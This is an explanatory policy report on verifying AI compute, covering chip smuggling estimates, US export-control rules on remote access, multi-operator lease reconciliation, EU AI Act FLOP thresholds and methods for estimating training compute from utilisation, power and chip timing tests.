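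Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 chips, with about 141,000 from Supermicro and about 111,000 from Megaspeed. If Megaspeed can explain its missing chips, the total will fall by more than a third. Few of the other entries rest on evidence as firm as a court admission. One exception is the figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global, which comes from a plea deal.

For its 2024 resale estimate, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It scales the result up because some buyers probably import chips without going through a dealer. Epoch AI took much of this method from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, so the broad agreement between their results is not independent confirmation. Five cases in the diversion list also appear in the resale list. Epoch AI acknowledges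 that averaging the two calculations narrows the combined range. The range would be too narrow if both calculations are wrong for the same reason, such as reporters missing the same kind of smuggling.

The estimate still makes it hard to argue that diversion is rare, because even its lower end is a quantity that export controls are meant to keep out of China.

### How often anyone looks

Post-shipment checks could catch some of this, but officials visit only a small share of recipients. In the early 2020s the Bureau of Industry and Security made on the order of a thousand end-use checks a year across all controlled goods and regions. FDD cites reports of staff shortages at the bureau. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, with money specifically for semiconductor enforcement, according to The Next Web.

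More visits would help, but the number of successful checks would still be a poor measure of diversion. If an inspector mistakes a dummy server for a real one, the visit counts as a success. A failed check is also ambiguous, because the company may have moved its equipment for legitimate reasons or kept bad records. Since officials tend to visit recipients they already suspect, the failure rate among those visits would probably overstate the rate among all shipments.

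The timing of visits also matters more than their number. The alleged diversions of spring 2025 took about three weeks, and the Commerce inspection came roughly seven months later. By then, an honest inspection could at most have established that the servers were gone.

### What the records still achieved

The Supermicro defendants allegedly needed a front company, false end-user papers, leases, a rented warehouse, a logistics firm and thousands of replicas. Without end-user checks and audits, they would have needed hardly any of that. Each extra step costs money and brings in another person who might talk or make a mistake.

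Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Part of that premium reflects scarcity, and part pays for the work and risk of evading the controls. Either way, Chinese buyers get less computing power for their money, but the premium also pays for deception. A 50% markup on $510 million of servers would bring in $255 million, which would easily cover the cost of the dummies and hair dryers.

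False records also make prosecution easier. It can be hard to prove that a seller knew where goods would end up, but a forged lease or a relabelled dummy is good evidence of intent. The obstruction count in Sun's plea may well be based on the staging and the false statements to the Commerce officer, although the public accounts do not link them. Other prosecutions are under way. Constantin reports that in early October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

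After the Supermicro arrests, an Nvidia spokesperson called enforcement "rigorous and effective" and said that diversion was a losing proposition because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Lack of support probably makes diverted servers less useful, but it evidently did not deter the buyers in this case, if prosecutors are right about the quantities.

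Nobody knows how many would-be smugglers the paperwork deterred. Detected cases include only people who went ahead, and Epoch AI's list leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. A buyer who gave up after seeing the end-user form would not appear in an indictment, a press investigation or the Chinese market. An estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could be correct whether the controls stopped several times that number or almost none.

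## What carries over from shipments to computation, and what does not?

Custody practice works fairly well for tracking where chips are, but rather badly for tracking what they do. The smuggling cases were about where chips went, whereas a deployment log also has to cover what chips did, including those that never left the building where the operator installed them.

| Point of comparison | Shipment of servers | Computation on those servers |
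|---|---|---|
| What remains afterwards | The servers, for years | A trained model or some answers, plus any records the machines kept |
| Identity | A serial number on every unit | A job number from the operator's software |
| Second count | Possible as long as the servers exist | Impossible once the job has ended |
| Handover | Crates change hands at a known place and time | The customer gets remote access and nothing moves |
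| Holders | Usually one at a time | Several companies at once, in different roles |
| Unit | Servers or chips | Chip-hours made available, or FLOP performed |
| Borders | Customs officers can open a crate | Only data crosses, usually encrypted |
| Making the record | Somebody fills in a form | Scheduling software writes an entry automatically |

The biggest loss is the ability to check by counting again. If an inspector miscounts the servers at a site, a colleague can recount them a month later, but if nobody records how hard a chip worked on a given night, no later visit can establish it. Electricity bills and network traffic may show that the site was busy, but somebody had to record those at the time too. As with burnt reactor fuel, the verifier depends on the operator's figures.

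Usually only another record from the same period can disprove a false entry about a finished job, so a verifier has to decide in advance which records it will need.

One advantage of computation over shipments is that its records can be countersigned quickly. The Commerce Department's inspection in the Supermicro case came about seven months after the alleged diversions. A datacentre's scheduling software records a job within seconds of its start, and an operator could countersign the day's entries every evening. Prompt signing leaves less time to invent a consistent false account, though it doesn't guarantee that the entries are true.

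### Signing for capacity

When a buyer signs for a delivery, it confirms that it has the goods. The nearest equivalent in a datacentre is the start of a lease, when the developer receives capacity, meaning the use of 4,096 specific chips from one date to another. Both companies can confirm that transfer.

Under a compute lease, the operator hands over access to chips rather than FLOP, and the developer decides how hard to run the chips. The same lease could yield five times as many operations at 50% utilisation as at 10%. The operator fulfils the contract either way, so its signature on the lease is not evidence of how many FLOP the developer performed.

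Electricity is a possible counterexample, since it also disappears as people use it, yet suppliers bill for it by the unit. This works because a sealed meter sits between the supplier and the customer, and both accept the reading. Chips have activity counters, but no comparable meter for FLOP is in general use. If such a meter were in general use, a developer could reasonably sign for FLOP too.

Capacity is still worth recording because it sets an upper limit on use:

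*maximum FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second*

A developer with 12,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, can do at most about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the 720 hours of June. A training run that started on those chips on 1 June can't have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of the month, whatever is in the job records. Reaching that total would take more than three months at full speed, or about eight at 40% utilisation. For some questions, a verifier therefore needs only a chip ledger, which records who held which chips and when. This ledger resembles a custody record, and an inspector can check part of it by visiting the racks.

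The chip ledger doesn't show whether chips were used for training or inference, or whether a month was busy or idle. That requires an activity ledger, which records what the chips did, but there is no lasting object to check it against. Keeping the two ledgers separate would prevent the strong evidence about chips from making weaker claims about activity seem more credible.

### Who sees what

Even the chip ledger is harder to compile than a shipping file, because several companies may hold the same chip at once. One company may own the building and another the chips, while a cloud company rents the chips out, perhaps through a reseller, to a developer whose customers send requests to its model. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 guidance on datacentre authorisations that different parties may own the datacentre, own the chips, provide physical security, provide logical security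 and have access to the computing power.

Each party sees part of what happens. The building's owner knows how much power a tenant draws but perhaps not which chips are in the racks. The chip owner has the serial numbers and the lease, and the cloud company knows which account used which machines and for how long. A reseller may know the real customer's name without seeing anything that runs. The developer knows what the work is for, but often not who else rents at the same site.

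The chain of capacity ends with the last party that holds whole chips. A developer that sells access to its model may serve thousands of customers from one group of chips in the same minute, so no customer has a chip to sign for. A record at the customer level has to count requests, text processed or actions.

### One developer, three operators

Large developers rent from several companies. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, which already uses Amazon's and Google's clouds, also agreed to lease capacity from Akamai. That deal is for work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, so a ledger restricted to AI chips would leave out $11.6 billion of computing. This might matter little for measuring total training computation but more for tracking what AI systems do, since the software tools they call often run on CPUs.

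In the invented example below, a developer uses AI chips from operators A, B and C throughout June. B doesn't own enough chips, so it leases some from A. The developer also gets chips from a reseller it hasn't told the verifier about.

| Lease | Chips | Declared by the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A to the developer | 4,000 | Yes |
| A to B | 2,000 | No, the developer is not a party |
| B to the developer | 5,000, including the 2,000 from A | Yes |
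| C to the developer | 3,000 | Yes |
| C to the reseller | 1,500 | No, the developer is not a party |
| Reseller to the developer | 1,500 | No, though it should have been |

The developer declares 12,000 chips. The verifier asks each operator how many of its chips ran the developer's work. A answers 6,000, because its software can detect the developer's staff logging in to the machines that B sublets. B answers 5,000 and C answers 3,000, so the operators' total is 14,000.

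A verifier who added up the operators' answers would count 2,000 chips twice and overstate the month's total by 1.44 million chip-hours. Comparing serial numbers reveals the duplicates, because the same 2,000 numbers appear in both A's and B's answers. Both operators reported these chips because A leased them to B. With the duplicates removed, the operators' total is 12,000 chips, which matches the developer's declaration.

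It is still wrong, because the developer had 13,500 chips. The missing 1,500 amount to 1.08 million chip-hours, or 11% of the developer's real use. All three operators answered honestly. C left those chips out because its customer was the reseller and C's records didn't include the developer's name.

Finding them requires a balance for every company in the chain:

*chips owned + chips leased in = chips leased out + chips in own use + idle chips*

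B owns 3,000 chips, leases in 2,000 and leases out 5,000, so its books balance. C owns 4,500 and leases out 3,000 to the developer and 1,500 to the reseller, so its books balance too. The reseller owns no chips, leases in 1,500 and has reported leasing none out, so it has to name a customer, show that it used the chips itself, or show that they sat idle.

To find the reseller, the verifier has to ask C about all its leases, because asking only about C's dealings with the developer would not reveal it. Operators may well resist, because a full list would reveal other customers' business. A shared platform like the one Avellar and Grunewald suggest for cloud audits could match leases without showing operators their competitors' customers.

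The leases need dates as well as quantities. If A rents the same 2,000 chips to B for the first half of the month and to another customer for the second half, adding up the chips in each lease would give 4,000, so the correct measure is chip-hours. The balance still won't catch everything. The reseller could name a shell company as its customer, and the verifier would need to know who owns that company to detect this. C could also own 6,000 chips and report 4,500, which the verifier would need sales records or an inspection to discover.

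### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies a formal role in collecting such evidence. Governments depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and the paper argues that cloud companies could act as intermediaries, as airlines do when they check passengers' identities and banks do when they watch for money laundering. The cloud companies would protect AI systems from theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify some of what customers told them, and sometimes cut off customers who broke the rules.

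According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies already have most of the information they would need, including billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From this they could probably estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. They couldn't confirm what data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. If a log entry gives its purpose as "further training of model M", the operator might therefore be able to confirm that the job was training, but not that the model was M.

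That would be an improvement on taking the customer's word, at least with honest customers. A developer trying to stay under a training threshold has a reason to make training look like inference, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion among the problems still to solve. They also want the rules to cover companies that run their own chips, so that a developer can't escape them by calling its use internal. But in such a company the record keeper is no longer an outsider.

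The American government had begun building part of this scheme when the paper appeared. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to domestic customers at the frontier, then add verification and enforcement. The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

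Customer checks came back through chip licensing. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have set worldwide conditions for buying advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it has imposed many of the same customer checks deal by deal, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. When it authorised chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, for instance, it said any licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

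So the government has adopted some of the record keeping but very little of the verification, and for a different purpose. The conditions concern foreign access and apply to operators that need an American licence to obtain chips. An American operator that serves an American developer from a datacentre in Virginia needs no export licence, and some of the largest developers get much of their compute that way.

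### How export law came to cover use

For years American export law treated renting a computer differently from shipping one. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it would have needed a licence to import.

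Under the first change, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026. Exporters thus needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could generally still rent them from a local datacentre.

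The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address rental directly by extending the bureau's authority to remote access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). Meanwhile, the bureau has used its existing power over the chips themselves in two rules that took effect in January and November 2026.

### The January rule

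On 15 January 2026 the bureau began reviewing licence applications case by case for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. The rule, published in the Federal Register, covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and also limits their memory speed. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under the rule, the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States.

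The exporter has to give the bureau a list of intended remote users, meaning cloud customers who will use the chips over a network. The list covers users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. Since the exporter doesn't normally know its customer's customers, it has to get the names from the buyer or another party to the sale.

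The exporter must also obtain a description of the buyer's customer checks and pass it on. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the company will not give remote access to military or other prohibited users. The cloud company also may not transfer the weights (numerical parameters) of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users or without the bureau's authorisation.

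These conditions extend well beyond delivery. Their weakness is that the buyer provides nearly all the information about users before receiving the chips. Like an end-user statement, the list records intentions. The rule doesn't require a later report of who used the chips, for how many hours or for what. However, the bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, and individual licences may add conditions.

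A testing laboratory does provide independent evidence, but on the narrower question of the chips' technical capabilities. The laboratory must check every shipment in the United States before export. It must have its headquarters there and must not be under Chinese control. It can't own or have a financial stake in any party to the sale, or benefit from the export except through its testing fees. It may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself, so the exporter can't set aside good units. It then certifies the chips' capabilities, and the exporter must give the bureau that certificate before the chips leave. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

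The laboratory's certification is close to a careful countersignature, because a qualified outsider signs only for what it has examined itself. But the laboratory certifies processing performance, memory speed and similar specifications, which anyone with a sample chip and the right equipment could measure again. The names of the remote users are much harder to check, and no independent party has to sign for them.

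### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026 applies to datacentres anywhere in the world. The bureau says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to bring protections on remote access further into line with existing controls on physical shipment.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a datacentre that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant if it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP at one datacentre or across linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Datacentres are linked if a network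 lets them share resources and balance work as a single whole.

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

With chips just under the January rule's TPP limit of 21,000, the threshold would be reached at about 570 chips. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips would perform a little under 10^25 FLOP in a year, about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in some American legislation. The rule therefore reaches operations much smaller than a frontier training run. It also measures capacity, because TPP is a speed, so the rule's threshold is the same whether the customer uses the chips heavily or leaves them idle.

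"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires datacentres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. An exporter that never asked who would use the chips would struggle to claim it didn't know.

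The duties continue after delivery. If a datacentre later starts providing significant compute to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale. Export law already treats a change in an item's use within one country as a kind of transfer, so the bureau can regulate a new cloud contract as a transfer of chips that have not moved. Datacentres already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

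The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how the rule adds up sites to be important subjects for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

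### Proving compliance

The rule's summary calls for due diligence and does not mention a usage log, but an operator would find it hard to prove compliance without one. Invoices alone might not be enough. A Chinese customer that uses 324,000 chip-hours on H200s in a 30-day month could be running 450 chips continuously, which is well below the threshold, or 400 chips for 27 days and 900 for the other three, which is above it if brief peaks count. The operator needs dated allocation records that show how many chips the customer held at once.

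The operator also needs ownership records for each customer, including resellers, because the rule covers compute provided "directly or indirectly". If several Chinese customers share a site, the operator has to know whether to add their compute together. The preamble refers to both "companies" and "an entity", so a cautious operator would probably add it together.

Network records matter because the threshold applies separately to datacentres that are not linked. A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H200s, 700 at each of ten unconnected sites, and each site would stay below the threshold. If the sites belonged to different operators, each operator would know about only its own 700. Finding the total would require comparing leases, the same method that exposed the reseller.

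All these records concern capacity, customers and connections, which operators can document fairly well. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on social media or in online shops, is harder to document because it depends on what the chips do. ByteDance, for example, runs very large recommender systems and also develops language models. If it rented 5,000 chips for recommendations, the lease would prove how many chips it rented, but the operator would need a reliable activity ledger or to inspect ByteDance's code and data to establish that none of them trained a language model.

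## How is compute counted, and how closely can the totals be reconciled?

An operator can sign for chip-hours, but most legal thresholds are set in FLOP. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chips' utilisation, which the operator normally can't see.

### Two routes to a FLOP figure

One route starts from the hardware:

*FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation*

The operator can vouch for how many chips ran and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. The utilisation figure generally comes from the developer. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. About 50% is already common for training.

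The other route starts from the model. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word), and

*FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four. A dense model with 600 billion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the trillion makes the answer 20 times too high.

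Because the two routes use different inputs, a verifier can compare them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss agreement between the two estimates as one way to check a declaration. A simple version is to work out the utilisation that the developer's figures imply:

*implied utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × seconds × peak speed)*

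Suppose a log shows 100,000 chips running for 29 days, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the developer says they trained the 600-billion-parameter model. The implied utilisation is about 40%, which is plausible. A result of 8% would suggest that the chips also did other work or that the software was very inefficient. A result of 120% would mean that somebody had left out chips or understated their speed. But a developer that knows the chip-hours in the log can choose a token count that gives a plausible utilisation, so agreement between the two routes is only modest evidence.

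A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits its numbers use. The figure of 9.89 × 10^14 is for Nvidia's H100 chip working with 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A verifier who uses the 16-bit speed for a developer that trains in 8-bit could miss half the work. American export rules largely avoid this problem because total processing performance adjusts for the number of bits, while a count of FLOP does not.

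### How the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the main guidance on measuring training compute for the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers may use either of two methods, and every operation counts equally whatever its precision.

As a rule, developers have to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, even the data they throw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. If it trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, it can also leave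 out the compute that trained the large one.

These exclusions mean that an honest developer's chip-hours won't add up to its official training total. A month of experiments may use millions of chip-hours and add nothing to the figure the developer reports. To reconcile the two, a verifier needs a third category for work that the developer has declared but that doesn't count under the law. A dishonest developer would want to put training that should count in this category.

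The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 6.3 × 10^24 or as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves it unclear whether the model exceeds the threshold.

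That is tolerable when the threshold only decides which models get closer scrutiny, since the Commission can ask about borderline cases. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. So a developer now has a good reason to keep the records behind its estimate. By October, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for any technical standard on general-purpose models, so the guidelines remain the main official account of how to measure.

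The threshold may change. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the Commission can change it without new legislation, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, when tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A higher threshold would also be easier to verify, because a developer would have to hide more chip-hours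 to cross it unnoticed.

### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

*10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours*

That is 100,000 chips for 29 days. Suppose the developer declares exactly this, the operator's records also show that it held those chips for the whole period, and both companies sign.

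If the developer's engineers actually achieved 50%, the declared model would have taken only 56 million chip-hours, or a little over 23 days, leaving 14 million for something else. At 50% utilisation, those hours provide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is two and a half times the EU's threshold and enough to train a second model with 300 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The log would still have no missing hours, and the operator's signature would still be accurate, since it supplied all 70 million.

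In general,

*hidden FLOP = declared FLOP × (true utilisation ÷ declared utilisation − 1)*

An error of ten percentage points therefore hides compute equal to a quarter of the declared total. Neither figure would look obviously wrong to someone comparing them, because 40% and 50% are both ordinary for a large training run.

The error also accumulates over time, as it does with a badly calibrated scale in a nuclear plant. If the developer kept all 100,000 chips busy for a year at 50% utilization but reported 40%, it could hide about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

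### Gaps in the chip-hours

Missing chip-hours are a separate problem. The same 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5% is about 44 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation could provide about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden computation. That is below the 10^26 threshold in some American legislation but six times the EU's threshold.

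The same percentage discrepancy amounts to more chip-hours in a larger fleet. The table gives the share of a year's chip-hours that a hidden run would need, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Fleet | Chip-hours in a year | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 88 million | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 chips | 876 million | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 chips | 8.8 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% |

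A verifier could leave a fairly large share of a 10,000-chip fleet's compute unaccounted for and still rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but in a fleet of a million chips, a 1% gap would be enough to hide one. Large fleets always have some gap because chips fail, jobs crash, and engineers take machines out of service. A rule that allowed every company the same percentage gap would let the largest companies hide the most compute.

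The pattern of the gap may be more informative than its size. A five per cent gap could mean that every chip is idle for 72 minutes a day, time that would be hard to use for a second training run without disrupting the first. It could also mean that 5,000 chips are missing from the log all year, enough to contribute to a large run across several sites. A verifier could tell these cases apart from a log with serial numbers and times, but not from a monthly total.

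### Assuming that the software was efficient

Baker and colleagues think compute is easier to account for than other things AI developers need, because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. Datasets and algorithms leave little physical trace, and water has many other uses. The researchers describe three methods of compute accounting that use sensors outside the chips. Each method also requires the verifier to confirm the developer's declared operations, for example by re-running part of the work.

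All three have to deal with the fact that a chip may do the same calculation twice. To save memory during training, a developer can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. *Model utilisation* counts only the unique operations, while *hardware utilisation* counts the repeated ones as well:

*model utilisation = unique operations ÷ operations possible at peak speed*

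*hardware utilisation = all operations, including repeats ÷ operations possible at peak speed*

If a developer recomputes the entire forward pass, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. A run with 40% model utilisation then has 53% hardware utilisation. The EU doesn't require developers to count the recomputed operations, so a FLOP counter on the chip would read a third higher than the legal figure.

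The simplest of the three methods assumes that declared work ran efficiently:

*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed model utilisation)*

The verifier compares the number of declared operations with the number of active chip-hours. To be safe, it assumes high utilisation, so each declared operation accounts for less chip time.

A developer can beat this method by secretly running faster than the verifier thinks possible. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the developer can hide the 14 million chip-hours in the earlier example. A chip manufacturer could help by understating its chips' peak speed, which would make the declared work seem to need more time. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or opening some up and scanning them.

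The opposite mistake produces a false accusation. Suppose the verifier assumes 50%, but an honest developer achieves only 40%. Its run of 10^26 FLOP would then account for only 56 million of its 70 million chip-hours, and the developer would appear to have hidden the other 14 million. A developer that ran at 50% and hid that much work would leave the same discrepancy, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart by arithmetic alone.

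The risk of false accusation is probably greatest for inference. A company may run its chips well below their most efficient speed to give users quick answers. If it operates at 10% utilisation and the verifier assumes 50%, four-fifths of its chip-hours will appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers reach it. This help would involve sharing engineering knowledge with a competitor or a rival country, though the recipient could pay for it.

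Customers who do no AI work are another difficulty, because they have no tokens or parameters to declare. A weather institute running simulations on AI chips, for example, could move the work to other chips, or the verifier could confirm that the work isn't AI by inspecting the institute's code or how data moves between its chips.

### Estimating operations from electricity

A verifier could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed from the power they drew:

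*total operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt*

It then compares the total with

*operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)*

The ratio allows for recomputation. The safest value is 1, which allows for none.

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips draws 700 watts during the 29-day run and recomputes nothing. Together they use about 49 gigawatt-hours. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by that energy gives roughly 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. A verifier whose figure for operations per joule is 10% too low will undercount the run by 10^25 FLOP, even if every electricity meter is accurate.

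A 10% error would be easy to make, because the energy an operation takes depends on the number of bits, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its cooling. Power rises faster than computing speed as the clock speeds up, so a chip's efficiency varies with its clock speed. The weather also has an effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3.

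A developer could exploit the uncertainty by choosing favourable explanations for its power use. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, readings from one server are consistent with either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, while readings from another are consistent with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer claims the smaller number for each server and declares 200 operations, although it performed 400. The verifier could reject this declaration because no sensible company would assign the work so inefficiently. That objection would be weaker in practice, because real readings would have many more possible explanations and some companies do assign work inefficiently.

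Developers can also hide work in the allowance for recomputation. If the verifier allows a ratio of 4/3 and the developer recomputes nothing, the developer can hide about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of other work alongside a declared run of 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier allows no recomputation, an honest developer that recomputes the whole forward pass appears to have hidden the same amount. The rule could cap the ratio in advance, but banning recomputation would make training considerably less efficient. This method works better for inference, where the ratio is normally 1.

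A few standard electricity meters can measure an entire datacentre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and each of those figures has its own error. Metering each AI chip avoids much of this subtraction but requires altering the servers and installing thousands of sensors. Either way, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

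### Matching a physical signature

The remaining method counts the chip-hours whose measurements look right for the declared work:

*chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical signature*

A signature could be the pattern of power use over time, or of data entering and leaving the machines. Training, for instance, often produces a repeating pattern because chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The verifier might learn the expected pattern by running the same work on similar chips that it trusts, or the developer might derive it from a model of the workload.

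A developer could try to cheat by finishing the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, then using the saved time for something else. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical this is. They also suggest using signatures to catch a developer that secretly exceeds the utilisation the verifier has assumed, because a faster algorithm might change the pattern. But an honest developer that improves its software halfway through a run might change the pattern in the same way, so the verifier would need to ask about the change before treating it as evidence of cheating.

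In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that power and similar measurements would probably not be enough to classify workloads reliably if a government was determined to cheat. Temporary access to the developer's code would help, because the verifier could then collect measurements from work it had already identified. They were more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones could still answer text requests, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. With enough such groups, a verifier could rule out large-scale training without knowing exactly how many operations they performed.

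Signatures and assumed efficiency can work together, since both count chip-hours. Combining assumed efficiency with the power method is harder for training because their cautious assumptions often conflict. The cautious assumption for assumed efficiency is that the developer achieves the highest possible model utilisation, and for the power method it is that the developer recomputes nothing, but the fastest way to train often involves some recomputation.

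### Testing whether a chip is busy

A verifier could count compute more easily by reading a chip's own activity counters, but it can't trust them at present. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Even an H100 has no sealed log of its use, and someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Sharing a chip between several customers obscures its activity further.

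They tested an approach that needs neither trusted counters nor special hardware. A challenger sends the chip a puzzle containing fresh random data, so the chip can't prepare an answer in advance. The chip returns the answer, and the challenger checks that it is right and records how long it took. After many rounds, the challenger compares the average time with a limit:

*longest acceptable average time = 1 ÷ minimum rate of puzzles*

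For example, if the chip has to complete at least one puzzle every two seconds, an average of three seconds per puzzle fails the test. One possible explanation is that the chip was also doing other work.

The puzzles stress different parts of the chip. One type requires a broad search that uses a lot of memory. Another is a chain of calculations that runs no faster when split across thousands of processors. A third uses large matrix multiplications, which make up over 90% of the floating-point operations in language models. A separate test measures how quickly the chip reads data, to check whether the data is in the chip's own fast memory.

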